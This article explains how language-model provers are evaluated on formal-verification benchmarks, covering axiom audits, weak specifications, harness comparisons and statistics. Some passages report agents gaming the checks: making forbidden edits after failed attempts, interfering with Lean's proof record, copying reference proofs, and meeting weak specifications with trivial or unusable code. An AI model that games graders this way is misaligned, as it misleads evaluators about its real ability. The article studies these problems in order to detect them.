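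The absence of cheating does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex is more honest than the models in VeruSAGE-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote one answer per task and could not run HOL Light, whereas the Verus agents kept editing until the verifier accepted their file or they gave up. An agent that sees its honest attempts fail has more opportunity, and perhaps more reason, to try a forbidden change.

### Auditing axioms in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

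Other interactive provers can also list what a theorem assumes. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from lemmas. Ordinary Lean proofs use no axioms beyond the three standard ones, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If the theorem's proof or any lemma it relies on is incomplete, the list includes `sorryAx`. Any other unfamiliar axiom needs an explanation.

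Rocq's equivalent is `Print Assumptions`, which Coq's *Vernacular commands* describes. A separate program, `rocqchk`, validates compiled libraries and can summarise their assumptions, according to the Rocq documentation. Isabelle accepts `sorry` only during interactive work or in `quick_and_dirty` mode, which a grader should switch off. It also records that a theorem proved with `sorry` depends on an oracle, a source that Isabelle trusts without a proof. The Isabelle manual gives `thm_oracles` as the command that shows this dependence.

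An axiom list is reliable only if the prover recorded the proof accurately, and code in a Lean submission can interfere with that record. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends stronger checks for both. The tool lean4checker runs compiled proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that a program added without the usual kernel check.

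The strictest option is a tool called comparator. The grader writes the theorem in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submission in a sandbox that restricts what its code can do. It then compares every definition used in the trusted and submitted statements, checks the axioms, and replays the proof in Lean's kernel. A second, independently written kernel can also replay the proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a submission that passes is guaranteed to prove the same statement, use only permitted axioms, and pass the kernel's check. These guarantees depend on the sandbox, the kernel and the trusted file being correct.

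Even this check is not enough when the model has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose a model must determine whether a conjecture is true by giving an answer *A* and a proof that the conjecture holds exactly when *A* does. A submission could define *A* as the conjecture itself. The proof would be valid but would not show whether the conjecture is true, so Reservoir's page calls for an additional reviewer on all such tasks.

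### When an axiom audit is too strict

A model can use a forbidden axiom without doing anything dishonest. Vero's axiom check rejected 368 results, most of them because Lean had evaluated a calculation with compiled code rather than in the kernel. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to prove that encoding any number from 0 to 57 as a symbol and then decoding it returns the same number. It had Lean test all 58 cases by running the compiled program. The claim is true and the method is a normal feature of Lean, but accepting the proof requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Ye and colleagues rejected 28 of the 53 proofs that GPT-5.5 had to produce for that project for this reason.

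A forbidden axiom can also come from the benchmark itself. Lwin tested coding agents on the 100 VeriSoftBench tasks that Xin and colleagues had adapted for Aristotle. Claude Opus 5 with a standard coding agent passed all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but 89 under a policy that allowed only the three standard axioms. The audits found no forbidden axioms introduced by the agents. In 12 of the tasks, the repository's own lemmas can bring in a forbidden axiom, and the reference proofs have the same dependencies. Six of these tasks involve compiled evaluation, and the other six involve `sorryAx`.

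Those last six are surprising, because Xin and colleagues meant to exclude every theorem that relied on a hole. Their filter seems to have missed some. Most of the affected tasks can still be solved under the strict policy. With Lwin's own system, which adds search tools and a reviewing agent, Opus 5 passed 96 tasks under that policy, so at least eight of the 12 have a proof that avoids the faulty lemmas. Reporting both scores, as Lwin does, separates breaches by the model from weaknesses in the project.

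An audit of axioms cannot detect copying. Lwin found accepted proofs that were almost identical to the reference proofs, and the logs recorded that the agents had accessed copies of the reference proofs on disk or online. The accepted proofs meet all five conditions for a valid solution, but they should not count as evidence that the model can write proofs. In 5 of 97 cases, the file Lwin stored differed from the one the agent had submitted. Recording a cryptographic hash of each submission lets a grader confirm that every check was run on the same file.

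### Proving that the benchmark is wrong

Strict grading is fair only if the task has a valid answer. Extraction can make a theorem false, and the developers of Atmosphere had written some false lemmas themselves. Vero allows an agent to report such faults by proving them. This is possible because each of its 2,705 specifications is a formal claim *S*(*x*) about an arbitrary implementation *x*. The audit accepts a proof of any of the following:

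- **The reference implementation is wrong.** For the reference implementation *r*, the specifications *S*₁(*r*), …, *S*ₙ(*r*) are not all true.
- **A specification is impossible.** No implementation *x* satisfies *S*(*x*).
- **Several specifications conflict.** An implementation exists for each one separately, but none satisfies them all.

Lean checks the proof, and a person then compares the specification with the original project and decides how to repair it. During development, this process found 38 defective specifications in nine of the 43 projects, as well as six groups of specifications that could not all be true at once. Ye and colleagues corrected all of them before the final evaluation.

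| Kind of defect | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Definition or meaning mistranslated from the original project | 18 |
| Missing condition on the inputs or operations | 17 |
| Reference implementation does not match the specification | 2 |
| Direct conflict between specifications | 1 |

The direct conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. One specification required a function to recognise "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character in certain ranges, one of which included "=", so no function could satisfy both. Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but an agent proved it in one line. The repair excluded "=" from the characters to be rejected.

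Seven of the missing conditions concerned bitmasks, which are rows of bits. Three of the affected specifications stated that combining two bitmasks gives a result as long as the first. This is false when the second is shorter, because the implementation stops at its end, so Ye and colleagues added the condition that both have the same length. The other four involved counting the 1s in a bitmask, and they failed for bitmasks so long that the count no longer fitted in 64 bits. Ye and colleagues proved all seven repaired specifications for the reference implementation, which is stronger evidence than another failed attempt to disprove them. The stronger check was warranted because their first repair of the four counting specifications had been wrong.

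Two agents carried out the audit. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 defects and Codex found 30, with 25 in common. If they had searched independently and all defects were equally easy to find, Opus's share of Codex's discoveries (25 of 30) would estimate its share of all the defects. The total would then be

33 ÷ (25/30) ≈ 40,

which leaves about two undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because two language models are likely to miss the same difficult cases. The 38 are not independent discoveries either. Sixteen of the 18 mistranslations came from a single project on Huffman coding, a method of data compression.

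### A valid proof of a weak specification

The audit finds specifications that are too strong but not those that are too weak. A weak specification is true, so nobody can disprove it, and it is usually easy to prove. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot ensure that specifications are semantically correct or complete, and rely on human review for this.

`MAX_PHYADDR`, the small Verus function from the beginning, is a good example. It should return the largest address of width *w*, 2^*w* − 1, but its postcondition requires only a result below 2^52. For a width of 32 bits, the right answer is 4,294,967,295, but any whole number from 0 to 4,503,599,627,370,495 would pass. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy the postcondition for every width, and Verus would verify it without annotations.

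A model that restores the deleted assertions in the original task has still written a valid proof and deserves credit, but the proof does not show that the function returns the largest address. A postcondition requiring the result to equal 2^*w* − 1 would express that property, and the version that returns 0 would then fail. The printed function is a simplified version of the one in NRKernel, so the example is not evidence of a fault in that project.

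In a connected project, other proofs can expose a weakness like this. For example, if a caller relies on the exact value, its proof will fail with the postcondition alone. The specification of a whole system has no such caller, so a mistake there can go unnoticed. A precondition that no input satisfies is worse, because any postcondition then holds trivially.

Weak specifications matter more when the model also writes the code. In one of Vero's two modes, the agent writes both the code and the proofs. One of the projects assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Its reference implementation uses the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient but hard to verify. Three of the four model configurations that Ye and colleagues tested replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment. It gives correct answers and meets all 19 specifications, but 20 workers and 20 jobs have about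 2.4 × 10^18 possible assignments. No specification covers running time, so the proofs are valid even though the program is unusable on a problem of that size.

A benchmark builder can look for weak specifications by breaking the code on purpose. If Verus still accepts `MAX_PHYADDR` after someone replaces its last line with 0, the postcondition does not describe what the function is for. The builder can rule out an impossible precondition by finding one input that satisfies it. These tests find only the mistakes somebody thinks to try, so a person who knows the program's purpose still has to read the specification.

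## Whether two provers were compared on equal terms

Even when every accepted proof is valid, a higher score indicates a better prover only if both provers worked under the same conditions. The table lists nine conditions that should match, each with a published comparison in which that condition differed.

| Condition | How it differed |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Graph2Tac, a prover built on a graph neural network, had trained on most of Rango's test projects, so the two could share only 496 of 10,396 theorems |
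| Context | Aristotle could see earlier lemmas from the theorem's file, which the main VeriSoftBench runs hide |
| Model | AutoRocq used GPT-4.1, and Rango used a model with 1.3 billion parameters |
| Attempts | A seL4 system tried thousands of proof steps per theorem, and its GPT-4o baseline wrote whole proofs |
| Repair rounds | On VeriSoftBench, Gemini 3 Pro had three per attempt, and Goedel-Prover-V2 had only its built-in feedback loop |
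| Tools | PALM could call the automatic prover CoqHammer, and AutoRocq could not |
| Time | One Verus agent had to stop after 20 minutes, and the other decided for itself when to stop |
| Money | Claude Opus 4.5 cost $13.65 per task on VeruSAGE-Bench, and o4-mini cost $0.81 |
| Prover version | PALM ran in Rocq 8.12, and AutoRocq ran in 8.18 |

The differences that matter between two provers depend on the claim. To show that one model is better than another, a researcher has to keep everything else the same, and a claim about search methods requires using the same model as well. Two finished products can differ internally, but they still need the same tasks, context and budget.

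### Counting attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved by at least one of *k* attempts. Running exactly *k* attempts per task gives a noisy figure, so researchers often run a larger number, *n*, and estimate pass@k for each task as

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here *c* is the number of attempts that the checker accepted, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* all failed. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

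If a prover makes ten attempts at a theorem and three succeed, its pass@1 is 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

Two provers with the same pass@1 can have very different scores at a higher *k*. If one always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other solves every task on five of ten attempts, both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first prover's pass@5 is also 50%, but the second's is 99.6%.

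Yang and colleagues ran o4-mini three times on 100 random tasks from VeruSAGE-Bench, with an agent they had designed for Verus. It solved 41%, 39% and 39% of the tasks in the individual runs, and 56% in at least one run. If every task had had the same 40% chance in each run, it would have solved about 78% at least once. If it had solved the same tasks each time, the total would have stayed near 40%. The actual total lies between these two figures, so luck decided some tasks, but many were out of reach. A team that reported the combined 56% next to a rival's single run would gain 16 points without improving its prover. The tests of RAIN on an unseen project avoided this problem by reporting both the average attempt and the best of ten.

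An "attempt" can also involve very different amounts of work. Pass@8 on VeriSoftBench allows eight proofs and up to three repairs of each, so Lean may check up to 32 versions. In their main results, Yang and colleagues gave each model one run per task, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 called Verus an average of 10.4 times per run.

GPT-5.3-Codex had much less help when it scored 5.3% on s2n-bignum-bench. Rao and colleagues allowed it one answer per theorem and no shell, web search or access to HOL Light. The prompt contained the goal and one worked example, but not the definitions used in the goal or the machine code that the goal described. Only 48 of its answers for the 859 theorems about whole routines passed the syntax check.

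A few rounds of error messages might have corrected many of the failed answers. Repeated checking raised Sonnet 4.5's score on VeruSAGE-Bench from 3% to 81%. The two benchmarks use different provers, so this does not predict how much GPT-5.3-Codex would gain. But its 5.3% score probably understates its ability and is not comparable with an agent's score. Rao and colleagues call the 5.3% an initial baseline.

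### A lead that depends on context

On the 100 VeriSoftBench tasks that Xin and colleagues adapted for Aristotle, Gemini 3 Pro proved 65% with the earlier lemmas from each theorem's file and 41% without them. Aristotle, which also had those lemmas, proved 69%.

Comparing Aristotle's 69% with Gemini's 41% would therefore show a lead of 28 points, 24 of which come from the lemmas. The mistake is easy to make because Gemini also scored 41.0% on all 500 tasks with a curated list of lemmas from other files.

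Xin and colleagues did not test Aristotle without the lemmas, because Aristotle needs a project that compiles, and removing the lemmas would have meant restructuring the source files. If Aristotle depended on the lemmas as much as Gemini did, it would prove about 45% without them. Gemini with the lemmas would then score 20 points higher than Aristotle without them, so which prover ranked higher would depend on which one received the lemmas.

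The matched comparison is not perfectly equal either, because Aristotle searched for proofs inside a compiled project, while Gemini had eight attempts with three repairs each. Xin and colleagues attribute the four-point gap to the compiled environment and the search together, so the gap does not show which underlying model is better.

### The same model in two harnesses

Yang and colleagues tested four models with two kinds of agent. The general agent was an ordinary command-line coding tool with a short prompt, and it decided when to stop. The specialised agent had a planner that chose among more than 16 narrower agents, such as one for induction and one for non-linear arithmetic. It stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes if it had not found a proof.

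| Model | General agent | Cost per task | Specialised agent | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | $0.81 | 41% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | $1.30 | 56% | $0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | $6.65 | 58% | $1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | $5.61 | 67% | $1.47 |

The specialised agent more than doubled o4-mini's score but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 14 points. It also reduced Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-5 from 14 points to two. A benchmark that used only one of these agents would be misleading about the gaps between models.

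The weaker models needed help with Verus. With the general agent, 38% of o4-mini's final proofs contained syntax errors, compared with 0.9% of Sonnet 4.5's. The specialised agent includes a Verus tutorial and a syntax-repair step, which Sonnet hardly needed. It also made Sonnet work on one error at a time, and on one memory allocator task Sonnet took ten such steps to find a correct proof. By then the 20-minute limit had passed, so the task counted as a failure. With the general agent, Sonnet solved the same task in two and a half minutes by adding 53 lines in three tries.

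That example shows that the time limit lowered the score, but not by how much. Every failed run of the specialised agent reached one of its two limits, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many would have succeeded with more time. Rerunning the failures with a longer time limit would separate its effect from that of the method.

The general agent also differed slightly between models, as o4-mini ran in OpenAI's coding tool and the other three ran in GitHub's. The 33-point gap between o4-mini and GPT-5 therefore reflects differences in both model and tool. The gap was 15 points with the specialised agent, which was identical for both.

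A harness can also fit some tasks better than others. Before designing the specialised agent, Yang and colleagues studied the human proofs of two projects that supply tasks to the benchmark, the memory allocator and a storage system, and interviewed their developers. On the 152 tasks from these projects, the agent raised o4-mini's score by about 44 percentage points, compared with about 20 on the rest. The two projects may simply suit this kind of agent, but the lower figure is the safer estimate for a new project.

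Server load can change a score. When the team first ran the open-weight model Qwen3.5 with the specialised agent, the server was also handling other jobs. Many requests timed out and the success rate fell sharply, so the team repeated the runs with no other jobs on the server.

Giving all models the same harness can therefore still favour some of them. It is more informative to test each model in several harnesses and publish all the results, as Yang and colleagues did for these four, although they did not run Opus 4.5 with the specialised agent because of the cost.

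The provers should also be compared on cost. Opus 4.5 solved 94% of the tasks at $13.65 each, and two runs of Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $11. In three of the harder projects, a second run of Sonnet 4.5 solved about 10% of the tasks that the first had failed. If that rate held in every project, two runs would solve about 83%, still well below Opus for similar money. About 26 runs of GPT-5 with the specialised agent would cost as much as one Opus run, but nobody has measured how many tasks those would solve.

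### Baselines in three papers

A paper that introduces a new prover usually compares it with older ones. The researchers know their own system best and have to run the others in an unfamiliar setting, so the baselines deserve as much attention as the new result.

He et al. report that their system proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems. GPT-4o, prompted with examples, proved 5.6%, and a Mistral model fine-tuned to write whole proofs proved 7.8%. The systems differ in model, training, search and tools all at once, so the gaps of about 70 points can't be attributed to any one of these. GPT-4o was also old by the time the paper appeared in July 2026. The amount of search differed enormously too. The new system tried an average of about 32,000 tactics on each of the 241 validation theorems it failed to prove.

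Sledgehammer is a much stronger baseline. Its 40.3% is about seven times GPT-4o's score and cuts the new system's lead to 37 points.

In an even closer comparison from the same paper, DeepSeek v3.2 with tree search, retrieval and Sledgehammer proved 52.0% of the 200 theorems, and He and colleagues' fine-tuned model proved 70.0%. With most of the setup matched, the advantage is 18 points rather than 70. They leave testing a frontier model as an agent to future research. Given the results on VeruSAGE-Bench, such an agent is the baseline most likely to change the ranking.

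The time limit is also unclear. He and colleagues state a limit of 120 minutes for all methods, but they also report that a successful proof took 139 minutes on average and that 80.8% of the proofs were found within two hours. The limit evidently did not apply to total running time. If these times are for the main system, it would have proved about 63% of the theorems with a two-hour cutoff.

Thompson and colleagues compared Rango with three older Rocq provers. Rango had a graphics processor and ten minutes per theorem. Tactician also had ten minutes but ran on an ordinary processor, because its search cannot use a graphics processor. Proverbot9001 had a limit on search depth instead of time, and most of its failures came before ten minutes had passed, so a longer search might have raised its score.

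Graph2Tac was the hardest prover to include because it runs only in Coq 8.11, and Rango was tested in 8.18. Thompson and colleagues used theorems from the three projects that Graph2Tac had not trained on, keeping only those whose statements were identical in both versions. Of these 496 theorems, Rango proved 276 and Graph2Tac proved 265. Thompson and colleagues point out that identical statements can still depend on definitions that changed between versions. These theorems may therefore not be equally hard for both provers.

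In the AutoRocq paper, Tu and colleagues compared AutoRocq with five baselines that had different stopping rules. Rango and Copra, another prover that calls GPT-4.1, had ten minutes, QEDCartographer had 512 steps, and PALM and Proverbot9001 ran until they finished. PALM needed an older version of Rocq, in which several of the test lemmas do not work. Tu and colleagues argue that the version hardly matters because AutoRocq looks up lemmas in whichever version it runs. That is a reason to trust AutoRocq's score, but PALM still lost credit for the lemmas it could not attempt.

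The AutoRocq paper tests whether AutoRocq's advantage came from GPT-4.1 by replacing Rango's own model with it. On a sample of 70 lemmas, this version of Rango proved 11% while AutoRocq proved 44%, and the paper attributes the difference to the agent's design. But the original Rango, with its far smaller model, had proved about 22% of the full set of 641 lemmas. GPT-4.1 probably did worse because Rango's prompts and search suit a model trained to use them. The substitution weakened Rango, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of AutoRocq's design.

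Copra is a better comparison because it used the same model and Rocq version as AutoRocq. It proved about 179 of the 641 lemmas (28%), and AutoRocq proved 198 (31%). AutoRocq's design therefore gives it an advantage closer to three percentage points than to 33 on these lemmas.

Unequal tools can also hurt the new system. On the 60 Linux kernel lemmas, AutoRocq proved 12 and PALM proved 10, but all of PALM's proofs relied heavily on CoqHammer, which AutoRocq did not have. With CoqHammer, AutoRocq's total rose to 18, increasing its lead from two lemmas to eight.

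### Theorems, lines and denominators

The unit of counting can change a result as much as the harness does. The system from He et al. proved 77.6% of the theorems, but those theorems account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. The human proofs average about three lines for the theorems it proved and about 16 for those it failed on.

The proof-line figure is the better guide to how much work the system could save, because the seL4 team found that effort grows in proportion to the lines of proof. The theorems Sledgehammer proved account for 15.0% of the lines. The new system's score is lower when measured in lines rather than theorems, but the ratio of its score to Sledgehammer's rises from 1.9 to 2.4.

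He and colleagues also report that the system reduces expert effort by 79.8%. To calculate this, they gave it the first part of each human proof and had it finish the proof. If it needed the first 30% of a proof, the saving for that theorem was 70%. A theorem it proved unaided counted as a 100% saving, whether the human proof had one line or fifty. These theorems contribute 77.6 of the 79.8 points, so the figure is nearly the same as the success rate and is a poor measure of the hours saved.

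He and colleagues' percentages also have different denominators, as the earlier count of missing theorems suggested. The recomputed rates below use the numbers of proved and unsolved theorems in each part of the dataset.

| Part of the dataset | Proved | Unsolved | Published rate | Proved as a share of proved and unsolved | Proved as a share of the original set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 788 | 241 | 79.8% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
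| Test | 811 | 199 | 89.0% | 80.3% | 75.3% |
| Test-hard | 568 | 252 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| All | 2,167 | 692 | 77.6% | 75.8% | 71.2% |

The recomputation confirms the mismatch. Even the published rates are inconsistent, since the overall rate implies about 2,790 theorems and the rates for the three parts imply about 2,710.

This hardly affects the comparison with Sledgehammer, because the overall rates for all the methods imply a total close to 2,790. The new system proved 1,043 more theorems than Sledgehammer, a lead of 37 percentage points on that total and 34 on the original set. The denominator matters much more to anyone comparing the 77.6% with a score from another paper.

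Relative percentages cause similar confusion. Tu and colleagues write that AutoRocq outperforms the best baseline, Copra, by 10.6% on the lemmas from C programs. AutoRocq proved 10.6% more lemmas than Copra, which is the difference of three percentage points given above. Thompson and colleagues write that Rango proves 4% more theorems than Graph2Tac, which is a difference of 11 theorems out of 496, or about two percentage points.

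### Whether the difference could be chance

Any benchmark is a sample of the tasks its builders could have chosen, and another sample would give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how large this effect is. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, an approximate interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Sonnet 4.5's score of 81% on 849 tasks has a margin of error of plus or minus 2.6 points. Yang and colleagues obtained the same margin with a bootstrap, which draws 849 tasks with replacement from the original set 10,000 times and records how much the score varies. For a score near 40% on only 100 tasks, the margin is almost ten points.

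Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to compare provers that attempted the same tasks. Most of the uncertainty comes from whether the sample happened to be easy or hard, which affects both provers alike. McNemar's test removes this shared uncertainty by ignoring every task that both solved or both failed. Among the tasks that exactly one prover solved, two equally good provers should each win about half. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if a fair coin decided each of these tasks.

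GPT-5's results show the advantage of the paired test. The confidence intervals for its success rates with the two Verus agents overlap slightly, at about 47% to 53% and 53% to 59%. But the specialised agent solved 137 tasks that the general agent failed, and the reverse happened on only 83. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

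The same test works for Rango, because Thompson and colleagues report how many theorems each pair of provers solved between them. Subtracting one prover's total from the pair's combined total gives the number of theorems that only the other solved.

| Comparison | Solved only by the first | Solved only by the second | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, general or specialised agent | 142 | 28 | below 10⁻¹⁸ |
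| GPT-5, general or specialised agent | 83 | 137 | 0.0003 |
| Rango or Tactician | 1,291 | 541 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Rango or Graph2Tac | 54 | 43 | about 0.3 |

Rango's lead over Tactician is far too large to be luck, although Tactician proved 541 theorems that Rango did not. Rango's lead over Graph2Tac could easily be luck, so the evidence does not show that either is better.

Sometimes the totals alone show that a lead is not statistically significant. Aristotle solved four more tasks than Gemini. Even in the case most favorable to Aristotle, where it solved every task Gemini did and four more, the p-value would be 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 100 tasks were therefore too few to establish a four-point lead. AutoRocq's three-point lead over Copra is better supported. Tu and colleagues report that all the baselines together solved only 19 lemmas that AutoRocq missed. Copra therefore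 solved at most 19 of those lemmas, and the p-value is at most about 0.02.

These tests treat tasks as independent, but theorems from one project often succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is larger than the formulas give. A small p-value also rules out only chance as an explanation. The difference between Sonnet 4.5's two agents is real, but the 20-minute limit may still account for part of it.

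In other cases, readers need the results for each task to judge whether a difference is real. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 101 tasks on s2n-bignum-bench at medium effort and 121 at high effort. If the two runs solved mostly the same tasks, the extra effort clearly helped. If they shared fewer than about 60, the difference could be chance. A published list of the tasks each run solved would let readers check.

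## What a high score shows about verifying software

Suppose a model scores 94% on a benchmark with none of the faults described so far. It is tempting to conclude that the model could have verified the systems behind the benchmark. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The model can re-prove most of the theorems in a finished project.
2. Verifying a project consists largely of proving such theorems.
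3. Therefore, the model could have verified the project.

A sound benchmark supports the first premise. The second is a claim about what verification work involves, and a proof benchmark cannot test it.

### What the model gets from a finished project

By the time a project is finished, its developers have made most of the difficult decisions, and each proof task includes the results.

| What the task contains | What the developers did first |
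|---|---|
| Correct code | Fixed the bugs that made proofs fail |
| A settled specification | Decided what the system should guarantee, and revised it |
| Useful definitions and invariants | Chose them so that many separate proofs would fit together |
| True statements | Corrected or dropped the false ones |

The finished files contain no trace of failed proofs or abandoned definitions. A theorem gets into a benchmark only if somebody managed to prove it, usually after adjusting the definitions until a proof was possible. In the one unfinished file from Atmosphere, five of the ten unproved lemmas were false as written. When a proof fails, a model working on a finished project can safely assume that the proof is wrong, whereas an engineer also has to consider whether the statement or the program is wrong.

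The word "most" in the first premise also matters, because a theorem about a whole system depends on its lemmas, and a single missing proof can leave it unproved. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench, but it proved every task in only three of the nine projects, the three with the shortest task files. The benchmark counts Anvil's library and its controller as separate projects. Yang and colleagues write that they have no evidence that models can break a project's overall goal into the right specifications and lemmas while also fixing bugs in the code.

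### Where the scores stand

Opus 4.5 proved 797 of the 849 tasks, or 94%. Other combinations of model and agent proved 15 of the 52 it missed, leaving 37 that none of the nine combinations could prove. Fourteen of these come from NRKernel, nine from Anvil's controller and eight from Atmosphere. Thirty of the 37 included the statements of the helper lemmas that the human proof uses, so having the right lemmas was not enough.

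Yang and colleagues checked every task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed. In NRKernel, it kept trying to see definitions that the developers had deliberately hidden, and missed that the lemmas about them were enough. In the storage system, the model did not expand a macro that generates some of the functions it had to reason about.

VeruSAGE-Bench-Hard, a harder collection of 95 tasks, combines the 37 unsolved tasks with the 58 tasks from Anvil's controller, which have their helper lemmas removed. Opus 4.5 has the best result, 25%, but this figure partly reflects how the team chose the tasks. Opus 4.5 scores zero on the 37 by definition, so all 24 of its successes come from the other 58. A second run would probably solve a few of the 37, since some of the failures may have been bad luck. Failed attempts can also be expensive, and Opus 4.5 spent more than $500 on one controller task before giving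 up.

Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and the published VeruSAGE-Bench results include no stronger model. Newer models have been tested on part of VeriSoftBench, the 100 tasks adapted for the Aristotle prover. Gemini 3 Pro had solved 65 of these. Lwin found that ordinary coding agents solved 99 or 100 with Claude Opus 5, 96 with Claude Fable 5, and 93 or 97 with GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the effort setting. When only Lean's three standard axioms are allowed, the newer models' totals fall to between 82 and 89.

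These scores are weak evidence of performance on the full benchmark of 500 tasks, which Lwin did not run. The best result there is still Gemini 3 Pro's 41.0%, from the original study by Xin and colleagues. The smaller set is also easier because its tasks include the earlier lemmas from each theorem's file.

Models have also recently been tested on Verus proofs for programming-contest problems rather than systems code. *VeriContest* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 proved 14.67% of a 300-problem selection with one attempt at each. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 proved 49 of 50 problems with up to ten iterations on each. Its first attempts succeeded 36% of the time, which is the figure to compare with GPT-5.5's, although the problem sets differ. The benchmark's reference proofs had been public since May 2026, before Opus 5.5 existed, so the model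 may have seen them in training.

### Asking for the code as well

Vero, the collection of 43 Lean projects described earlier, tests more of the work of verifying software. Ye and colleagues translated 13 projects from Dafny, Verus and Coq, and 30 from ordinary Python libraries. The agent receives the data types, the signature of each function and all the specifications. In one mode it also receives the code and writes only the proofs, and in the other it writes both. It has 90 minutes for each project, and the main score counts a project only if the agent proves every specification.

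| Agent | Projects completed, code and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

When writing both code and proofs, the best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 63% of the projects. If it had an independent 87.3% chance on each specification, it would complete a project of average size (63 specifications) about once in 5,000 tries. It did far better than that because its failures were concentrated in a minority of projects. Nine of the 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left to prove. According to Ye and colleagues, the remaining specifications typically depend on the same few invariants, which the agent never found. More attempts at the individual proofs would therefore not help much.

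The other runs lacked the helper theorems that the completed projects relied on. In a typical one of the 82 complete solutions across all agents and both modes, over 70% of the lines of proof were in helper theorems the agent wrote itself. In 80 of the 82, at least one helper was used to prove several specifications. Other runs that wrote both code and proofs passed specifications 84% of the time when GPT-5.5's solutions had needed no helpers for them, and 51% of the time when GPT-5.5 had needed a chain of four or more. A benchmark that supplies the helper theorems removes much of this difficulty.

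Supplying correct code made little difference to how many projects the agents completed. Four agents each attempted 43 projects, for 172 pairs of agent and project. In 17 pairs the agent completed the project only when it had the reference code, and in 13 only when it wrote its own, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent that writes its own code can choose a program that is easy to verify, even if it is slow. The programs are also short, with a median of 65 lines in GPT-5.5's solutions, and bugs are likely to matter much more in an operating system.

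The time limit probably lowered some scores, since Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still adding proofs when their 90 minutes ran out. Lwin describes a much larger proof that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, completed with more time. It shows that every computation in the calculus of constructions, a logical system related to Rocq's, terminates, and it has 233 files and about 28,600 lines. A person restarted the work from checkpoints and gave strategic guidance, so the proof doesn't measure what the model can do alone.

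### Asking for the specification

Vero still provides the specifications, but in *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested models that had to write their own. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects, each with a known correct fix. For each one, they built a formal specification, a proof, and a version of the fix in a language that a verifier can check. Verifying everything the new code calls would be impractical, so they described the unchanged functions with axioms and tested those axioms by running the real functions on many inputs.

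In one report, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a box that was far too large would pass.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 different amounts of help and measured how many of its fixes passed the original project's hidden tests. They repeated the formal verification experiments with three verifiers, and the table gives the averages.

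| What Opus 4.8 had besides the report | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 84.8% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 95.1% |

Giving the model a correct specification raised its success rate by ten points, although about three of these came from revealing where the fix belonged. Having the model write its own specification did not help. The success rate barely changed when the code also had to pass verification against that specification, which suggests that the model could do the proofs but often wrote specifications that were too weak.

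Ma and colleagues confirmed this with a separate test of the specifications alone. Only 56% passed an audit by other language models, which looked for concrete counterexamples. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that the specification covered only part of the behaviour the report required. It might describe one function correctly but put no constraints on another that also needed to change. The auditors can make mistakes, so the 56% is approximate.

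The ten-point gain may overstate how much specifications help in ordinary work. The agent that wrote the correct specifications had seen the fix and the hidden tests, and it adjusted each specification until code that met it would pass those tests. Opus 4.8 therefore got some information from the specification about how its work would be graded. Proof tasks from finished projects give models a similar advantage, because the specifications include what the developers learned while finishing the work.

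*OSVBENCH*, an earlier benchmark by Li, Jiang and colleagues, tests how well models write specifications for operating-system code. Its 245 tasks come from Hyperkernel, a small verified kernel. For each task, the model reads a description of a system call (a service that programs request from the kernel), the code that implements it, and five worked examples. It then writes a specification of how the call should change the kernel's state. The researchers run Hyperkernel's verifier with this specification on several versions of the kernel, some with deliberate bugs. The specification counts as correct if the verifier gives the same results as it does with the human-written one.

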